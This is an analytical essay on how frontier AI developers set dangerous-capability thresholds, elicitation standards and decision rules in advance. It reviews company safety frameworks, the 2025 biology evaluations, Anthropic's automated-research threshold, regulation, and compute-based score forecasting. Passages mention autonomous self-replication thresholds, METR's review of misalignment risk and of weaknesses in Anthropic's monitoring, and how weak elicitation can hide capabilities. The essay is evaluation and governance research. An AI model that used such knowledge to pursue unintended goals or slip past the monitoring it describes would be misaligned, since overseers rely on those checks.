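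Using the upper limit causes more false alarms, which developers can reduce by writing more tasks. A model with a true rate of 40% would be cleared only about one time in five on this test, but nearly four times in five on a test with 200 tasks. Developers also need to state exactly which limit they mean, because a model that solved 14 tasks would be cleared under a one-sided 95% limit but not under the two-sided interval used here.

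If the rule instead counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the original score of 12 out of 40 isn't enough to work out the new one. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 30%. If it has an independent 30% chance on every attempt at every task, its expected score is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A case in between may be more realistic, such as a model that always solves 8 tasks, solves 16 others a quarter of the time and never solves the remaining 16. It would average 12 tasks with one attempt each, but about 23 with ten, or 58%, which is above the danger line.

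The number of attempts allowed can change whether the same model counts as dangerous, and the right number depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack worked and try again with little effort. A novice in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that the model's advice was wrong, so allowing the model ten attempts would be too generous. The threshold must also be based on the same number of attempts, because comparing a model's best of ten with the results of experts who had only one try would exaggerate the model's ability.

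Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks also do not amount to 400 independent results, because the test still contains only 40 tasks. Treating 120 successes in 400 attempts as independent would shrink the interval to about 26–35%. NIST, the US standards agency, proposed statistical models for this kind of data in its report AI 800-3 (2026) and found that they often measure the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

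### Conflicting results and saturated tests

A developer that runs several tests has to say how it will combine the results. In one STREAM sample, the developer raises the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that novices' success rises by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Rules like this are clear, but they give strong and weak evidence the same weight. If the model raised novices' success by 60 points and met only one other condition, the risk level would stay the same.

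The developer could instead act if any one test gives a high result. This is safer, but every added test brings another chance of a false alarm. For most purposes, it is better to rank the tests beforehand. A good uplift trial could then overrule an alarming score on a written test, but only if it met a stated minimum size and used the model in question. One convincingly low score on a true bottleneck should be enough to rule out the threat, however well the model does on other tests. The developer should name the bottlenecks before testing, so that it can't later declare whichever test the model did worst on to be the essential one.

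When a test saturates, it can no longer show that a capable model is safe. A registered rule should say when the developer will retire the test, and that the capability counts as unresolved until a harder test is in place. This would keep the developer from raising the threshold until the model is below it again. It would be better to retire a rule-out test once the developer's leading models routinely exceed its threshold than to wait for near-perfect scores, which models may never reach. McCaslin and colleagues note that scores on some biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because of errors in the questions. The replacement needs its own version number and threshold, and running both tests on a few older models would show how the scores compare.

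### The action and the right to change the rule

The registration should attach an action to every possible result, including an unclear one. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a decision rule with three outcomes, which are success, a clear negative and everything else. For the third, the researchers had to name what prevented a verdict and what would settle it. The default for unclear results matters in AI safety because a developer that can release a model whenever the evidence is unclear has little reason to run decisive tests.

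Researchers can write their conclusions in advance. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers drafted the claim that would follow from each outcome before collecting the data. All three of their initial criteria failed, and they reported the failures and designed the next stage around them. A developer could similarly draft the paragraph it would publish if its model crossed the threshold, and find out early whether its managers are willing to sign it.

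Someone also needs the authority to change the rule. The safety team understands the tests best but works for the company that wants to release the model. A board committee has more authority but belongs to the same company. An outside body is the most independent but may be slow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 company policies with provisions for accountability and updates, so most of these companies already have a section where they could state who may change the rule. The safest arrangement lets the company tighten the rule by itself, requires outside consent to loosen it, and allows no changes between the first test run and the release decision. Each change should come with the reasons for it, the scores staff had already seen, and the verdict under the old rule.

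Outsiders must be able to verify when the developer wrote the rule. One way is to publish a hash, a short code computed from a file. Editing the file changes the code, so the developer can keep a sensitive rule secret and later prove what the rule was. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) uses "preregistered" to mean that the researchers hashed the plan in their own repository and did not lodge it with anyone else. This is useful discipline, but outsiders have to trust the repository's dates. A company could also hash several rules and later reveal only the most convenient one, so it is better to deposit a single rule with a third party before the first test run.

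*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a full procedure in which evaluators register their plan before collecting data, then register a final report that explains every deviation from it. Either registration can be public or private. According to the paper, the procedure suits audits and other high-stakes decisions but may be counterproductive when time is very short. Tests before a release are often both high-stakes and rushed. A developer can reduce this problem by writing the rule for which result counts as dangerous once, well before the model is ready, and updating it between models.

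### Stating the assumptions and reporting the result

Even a precise rule depends on assumptions that cannot be checked by running the test. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend these assumptions. When developers evaluate an existing model, they assume that they have identified all the important threats, that the proxy tasks measure the dangerous abilities, and that the testers elicited those abilities fully. In the 40-task example, the second assumption would be false if criminals could do serious damage using skills that the tasks do not cover.

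For future models, the developer also assumes that it has found a precursor to each dangerous ability, that its tests can detect these precursors, and that the warning will come early enough. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulation to halt development if a developer's justification is inadequate, not only if a test shows unacceptable danger.

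Applied strictly, this proposal could stop frontier development today, and much would depend on who decides what counts as adequate. But developers can adopt the first half of the proposal without waiting for regulators. They can write down each assumption, the evidence for it, and the finding that would make them abandon it. For example, if an uplift trial later shows that novices succeed with a model that did badly on the proxy tasks, the developer should stop using those tasks to clear models.

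STREAM covers what the developer should publish afterwards. Five of its 28 criteria concern the interpretation of results. The developer should explain how the evidence led to its conclusion about risk, and what results would have changed that conclusion. It should predict how performance may improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if it is releasing the weights. It should also say how long the responsible team had to consider the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements. Under a separate criterion, the developer should state which scores would indicate that the capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before or after the test.

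These requirements cover only disclosure. A developer earns full credit for stating whether it preregistered its interpretation, even if the answer is no, and a flawed test can meet every criterion if the report describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. It still helps anyone checking for a registered rule, because a developer that follows the standard has to say when there isn't one. Researchers have begun comparing published reports with it.

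### A model registration

The registration below continues the security example, with invented details. It allows ten attempts per task because the attackers it describes could easily retry. The model that averaged 12 tasks with one attempt each and 23 with ten would therefore reach the threshold.

| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals without specialist training use the model to shut down hospital networks. |
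| Capability | Given a one-line request, the model can take over a typical hospital network as reliably as an experienced security tester. |
| Tasks | An outside firm writes 40 tasks in simulated networks and keeps them from our staff. Experienced testers solved half, with one day and unlimited tries per task. |
| Elicitation | Our testers spend at least six weeks on separate practice tasks, and continue until two weeks of work add less than two percentage points. The outside firm then tests versions with and without safety training, using standard hacking tools but no internet access. |
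| Score | We count the tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts, and use the higher-scoring version. |
| Interpretation | 0–13 tasks: below the threshold (the upper 95% limit is under 50%). 14–19: unresolved. 20–40: threshold reached. |
| Action | Below: we may release the model, and test again within three months. Unresolved: we delay release until a human uplift trial, with a size and limits we register beforehand, settles the question. Reached: we delay release until an outside evaluator confirms that our safeguards stop this misuse, and we secure the weights immediately. |
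| Conflicts | A low score on another test does not cancel a high score on this one. |
| Saturation | If two successive models reach the threshold, we retire the test and treat the capability as present until a harder test replaces it. |
| Assumptions | The simulated networks resemble real ones, and attackers will not elicit much more than we did. We attach our evidence, and will withdraw any clearance if either proves false. |
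| Changes | We may tighten this rule at any time before testing. Loosening it requires the outside evaluator's written consent. Nobody may change it between the first test run and the release decision. |
| Record | We deposit this text with the outside evaluator before the first run, and publish it with the results and every earlier version. |

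## What companies and regulators have fixed in advance, and what happened

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publish safety frameworks, but none of these frameworks contains a rule as complete as the registration above. Most of their thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. Three of the companies have also dropped earlier promises to test at fixed intervals of effective compute.

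| Company and version | What it fixes in advance | What an earlier version promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Thresholds in words, one of which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress; a risk report every three to six months | 2023: tests named in advance, a sixfold safety buffer, and no training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thresholds in words; warning scores that the framework mentions but does not list | 2023: no release above "medium" risk; tests at every doubling of effective compute |
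| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Thresholds in words; alert levels on early-warning tests, without the numbers | 2024: tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| xAI, August 2025 | Two numerical limits on how a model behaves | February 2025 draft: a final version within three months, which took six |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could create unprecedented routes. A system at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. The framework also includes automated tests with warning scores set in advance, but the scores appear in the system cards of individual models, such as the 50% and 80% levels for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, rather than in the framework. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*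 criticizes the framework for saying almost nothing about the evals themselves.

The 2025 version also made OpenAI's response to a dangerous result less definite. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's response therefore depends partly on its competitors and can't be predicted from a score alone.

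Google DeepMind's alert levels are meant to go off early enough that a model cannot reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Outsiders cannot judge whether this safety buffer is wide enough without knowing the scores or the size of the margin. In 2024, Stein-Perlman could at least compare the alert levels with the sixfold testing interval and show that the two were incompatible.

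xAI does publish numbers. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information about biological and chemical weapons, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but they measure a model's behaviour and not its ability. A model could meet both and still help design a pathogen for anyone who found a way around its refusals.

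### Why Anthropic gave up preset tests

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed. Anthropic's 2023 policy came fairly close to preregistration. It named sample tasks for testing autonomy, required a sixfold buffer and set aside 1% of compute for elicitation.

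A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and listed four shortfalls in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, though the change arguably required an update. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

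Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the weak elicitation and untested buffer are more serious, and outsiders would have struggled to discover either if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

Anthropic then loosened the rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the changelog that preset tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. From October 2024, staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because researchers could not yet determine how large a buffer should be. It also extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

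The same revision changed the threshold for autonomous replication, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2023, reaching this threshold would have triggered stronger safeguards. Under the revision, it became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger while it was still developing a sense of the threats, and no longer believed that this level of ability required the stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman had withdrawn his accusation because the old wording was ambiguous, and the new wording resolved that ambiguity in Anthropic's favour. This was the official revision he had asked for, although Anthropic did not say in the changelog how close its models were to the old threshold.

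Anthropic's arguments are good reasons to replace tests regularly, but weaker reasons not to name them at all, because a company could name its tests a month before each release and use different ones for the next.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The company now says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Under the new policy, developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

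The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current version separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

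Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it will match their safety. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, so these promises may rarely constrain it. GovAI thinks that being honest about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

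### The biology results of 2025

In the spring of 2025, three companies released models that did very well on biology tests. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological weapons. Giving novices that help would have put the models at the High level. OpenAI's o3 was close to saturating one of four written tests, and matched or clearly beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, and did not say what result would have led it to decide otherwise.

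Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. It published the model's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added expert scores. The model did better than experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

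Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biology capability in Claude Opus 4, so it applied stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and did not need them. Anthropic's report listed thresholds for many of the tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests Anthropic based its decision on. The report repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak evidence of safety because a less capable model can still be dangerous.

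One of the tests came from LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. In its report on the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had called this test saturated and said it was no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the next report, Anthropic noted that the new models scored below the threshold on the same test but did not mention its earlier statement. There may have been a good explanation, but a rule for retiring saturated tests would have required Anthropic to give it.

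Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. This is plausible, but changing the required safeguards just before they are first needed gives outsiders the same reason for suspicion as moving a score threshold.

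Stein-Perlman reviewed the three companies' reports in June 2025 and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. The usual problem was that a company reported a high score and a reassuring conclusion without connecting them. An OpenAI model, for example, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI said that its models did not do well enough on these challenges to be dangerous, but did not say what score would indicate danger.

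Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one of its models, while METR got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, so they do not show how common weak elicitation was, only that its effect could be large enough to move a model across almost any threshold.

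In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the same three reports with STREAM, the reporting standard described earlier. At least one of the reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but the best-documented test for Gemini 2.5 Pro met only five of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test for Opus 4 met 11 of 23. None of the reports stated concretely what results would have falsified the company's conclusions.

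The comparison also shows that a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI used an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When the test's creators required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Scoring the reports involved judgement, and all three researchers had helped to create STREAM. Two of them scored most tests independently before all three settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The researchers had chosen unusually detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

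### Assuming the capability

Companies then began to apply safeguards without establishing that a model was dangerous, as Anthropic had done for Opus 4. In June 2025, OpenAI announced it was strengthening its protections as its models approached the High level in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the company's early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

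This amounts to a cautious default for unclear results, which a good registration would contain. It also means the company doesn't have to explain exactly where the threshold lies. But a false alarm did fairly little harm here, because the companies could still release the models if they added filters, monitoring and better security. That cost them some money and annoyed some legitimate users. A false alarm would be much worse for a company at a level where it may have to stop using the model internally.

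OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the past few days, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold.

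OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including during training, and said it would involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing. This counts against Stein-Perlman's 2025 view that eval results would not affect companies' decisions much. However, OpenAI's announcement contained no scores, so outsiders could not tell whether it had followed a rule set in advance or made a judgement at the time. They would also find it hard to say what evidence should later be enough for OpenAI to rule out the Critical level.

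### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's most difficult threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold in two. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out the lower level was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

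The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how subjective these assessments had become. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

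Five employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the employees whose answers allowed the release. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out.

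METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from use is only available after release, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to release a model.

Anthropic dropped the lower level as a threshold in its rewritten policy of February 2026. A model reaches the remaining threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The company notes that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

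Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two years at that rate give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if effective compute grows that much in one year. This is much harder to achieve than doubling researchers' output, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

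Anthropic revised the definition again on July 8, 2026. Under the new wording, a dramatic speedup from AI tools does not count toward the threshold if other factors slow research down enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic argued that it wanted to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady pace might continue. The revision came one week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Because the revision narrowed the ways to reach the threshold, anyone judging it would want to know the verdict under both wordings.

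The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would be growth of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. No current method can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Anthropic needed to say in advance whether the threshold was met only when its best estimate reached two, or also when two lay within the range of uncertainty.

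In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. Covering expected progress makes sense because, by the time test scores reveal an acceleration, the research behind it has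 already happened. In an earlier version of the same filing, Anthropic had admitted that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

If a company can meet a threshold based on what it expects of future models, outsiders can't check whether it has done so without seeing its forecasts, and Anthropic did not publish its own. It did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic did not allow it to discuss them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

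Under its policy, Anthropic must now obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including threats from its own staff and models. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The policy allowed Anthropic to pause at any time but did not require a pause once the threshold was reached, so outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy.

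### What outside reviewers could establish

Anthropic's August report also argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

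The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. It deserves credit for letting critics publish, although its power to block the review reduces the assurance the review can offer.

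When safety rests mainly on a model's limited capability, someone has to show that the capability is limited, and this is becoming harder. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and still could not set an upper bound on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked consistent with the existing trend. A forecast therefore provided some of the evidence that would once have come from a rule-out test.

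### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring both practices. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. For each serious risk, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

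The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It also has to choose points during development, defined for example by time or training compute, at which it will run lighter tests.

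These requirements leave companies considerable freedom, because companies write the tiers themselves and a tier can be measurable without being tied to a particular benchmark score. Companies send the full framework to the EU's AI Office but publish only a summary, and only if one is needed. Regulators can therefore compare a company's forecast with what happened, but the public may not be able to.

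California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law does not set the thresholds, require them to be numerical, specify when developers must choose them, or require forecasts. But developers must follow the framework they publish, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

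SB 53 therefore makes a clear promise riskier than a vague one. A company that promises to delay release if a model scores above 50% could face a penalty for releasing one that scores 55%. It probably could not if it had promised only to "consider all relevant evidence". This gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks, unless regulators or customers reward precision.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the newest federal arrangement in the United States, is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they have until December 31 to do so, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require each company to give its auditor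 the score thresholds and testing conditions before the first test run. Otherwise, the auditor may have to judge a company's conclusions against criteria the company chose after seeing the results.

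## Forecasting scores from training compute

A developer can make the estimate that the EU's code requires by using its own smaller models. It trains several models of increasing size with the same methods, gives them all the same test, fits a curve relating score to training compute, and extends the curve to the compute planned for its next model. The smaller models cost much less to train, so the developer can have a forecast before it starts the larger training run.

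### The curves for loss and for scores

Developers usually begin with loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 11% (e⁻²·² ≈ 0.11).

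Among models that a developer trains with the same methods, loss falls with training compute C along a power law:

L = c + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here c is a floor that the loss can't go below with any amount of compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer estimates a, b and c from the small models. Suppose c is 1.7, b is 0.05 and a small model has a loss of 3.0, which is 1.3 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89. With 1,000 times the compute, that part shrinks to 0.92, so the predicted loss is 2.62. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the part above the floor forms a straight line, which is easy to extend.

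The small models need careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted power laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on larger ones. They could not see the power law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. It was clear with 64, but they needed 256 to predict the larger models accurately. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings, so poor tuning weakens small models more and may lead a developer to overestimate how fast ability rises with compute.

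A test score cannot follow the same kind of curve, because it has to stay between 0 and 100%. Forecasters often use an S-shaped curve instead, in which the log-odds of success rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. For a score S and effective compute E:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = k + s × log₂(E)

The slope s is the rise in log-odds for each doubling of effective compute. If s is 0.5 and a model scores 10%, successive fourfold increases in effective compute raise the score to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86%. The score rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, even though s is constant. On a multiple-choice test, forecasters apply the formula only to the part of the score above what guessing would give.

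Developers often forecast a score in two steps. They predict the new model's loss on the test questions from its training compute, then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve (*Item Response Scaling Laws*, 2026). In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that predicting the score directly from compute was more accurate, because errors in the two steps compound. They used a slightly different S-shaped formula on 12 benchmarks. For models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit the curve, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

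That is encouraging for anyone who tests at sixfold intervals, but the conditions were favourable. One team trained all the models in a consistent way and excluded from the fit any that scored less than five points above chance. A developer testing for a dangerous ability may have only models that score below that cutoff.

Forecasters can also predict scores without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from earlier stages of its training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. But such a network doesn't give developers a slope they can use to set a warning score.

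### Why loss is easier to predict than a score

Averaging explains part of the difference. A developer can measure loss over millions of tokens, while a benchmark may have only a few hundred questions.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual multiple-choice questions through each step of the scoring and found another reason scores are hard to predict. On a benchmark of school science questions, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the answer options added up to 100%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

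Whether a model chooses the correct answer also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and no wrong answer more than 15%. A larger model gives the correct answer 30% but gives one wrong answer 35%. The small model gets the question right and the larger model gets it wrong, even though the larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

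### OpenAI's registered prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast a leading model's performance this way. Shortly after training began, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, and the prediction was very close.

Before training ended, OpenAI also registered a prediction for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, this time using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It averaged the logarithms of each model's success rates on the problems and fitted a power law to the averages. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose curve OpenAI published. It was almost as accurate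 for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI left out the hardest problems because it could not measure the small models' success rates on them. If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its success rate is undefined. Developers can reduce this difficulty by allowing more attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail ten in a row, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Even so, the method worked for problems that weaker models could sometimes solve, while safety testers most need forecasts for tasks that no current model can do.

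The ordinary score also cannot be calculated from the average logarithm alone. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary score is 50%. If it solves both 30% of the time, its ordinary score is 30%, but the average logarithm is the same. OpenAI's successful forecast was therefore narrower than a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score.

The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, whatever happened afterwards. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but it did very well.

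OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so readers have to trust the company about when it made the forecast. It also withheld GPT-4's training compute and size, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation. But it said accurate capability forecasts were important for safety, and planned to register more of them before large training runs began.

### Individual tasks and averages

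David Owen of Epoch AI looked at a wider range of tasks in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, for models whose training compute differed by a factor of up to 100,000. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks.

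A combined score is easier to predict because a surprising gain on one task can offset a surprising loss on another. But a developer worried about a particular danger, such as a model helping with a step in making a weapon, cannot rely on errors cancelling across unrelated tasks. It could instead write many tasks that test the same ability and forecast the average score, which should be more predictable than the score on any one task.

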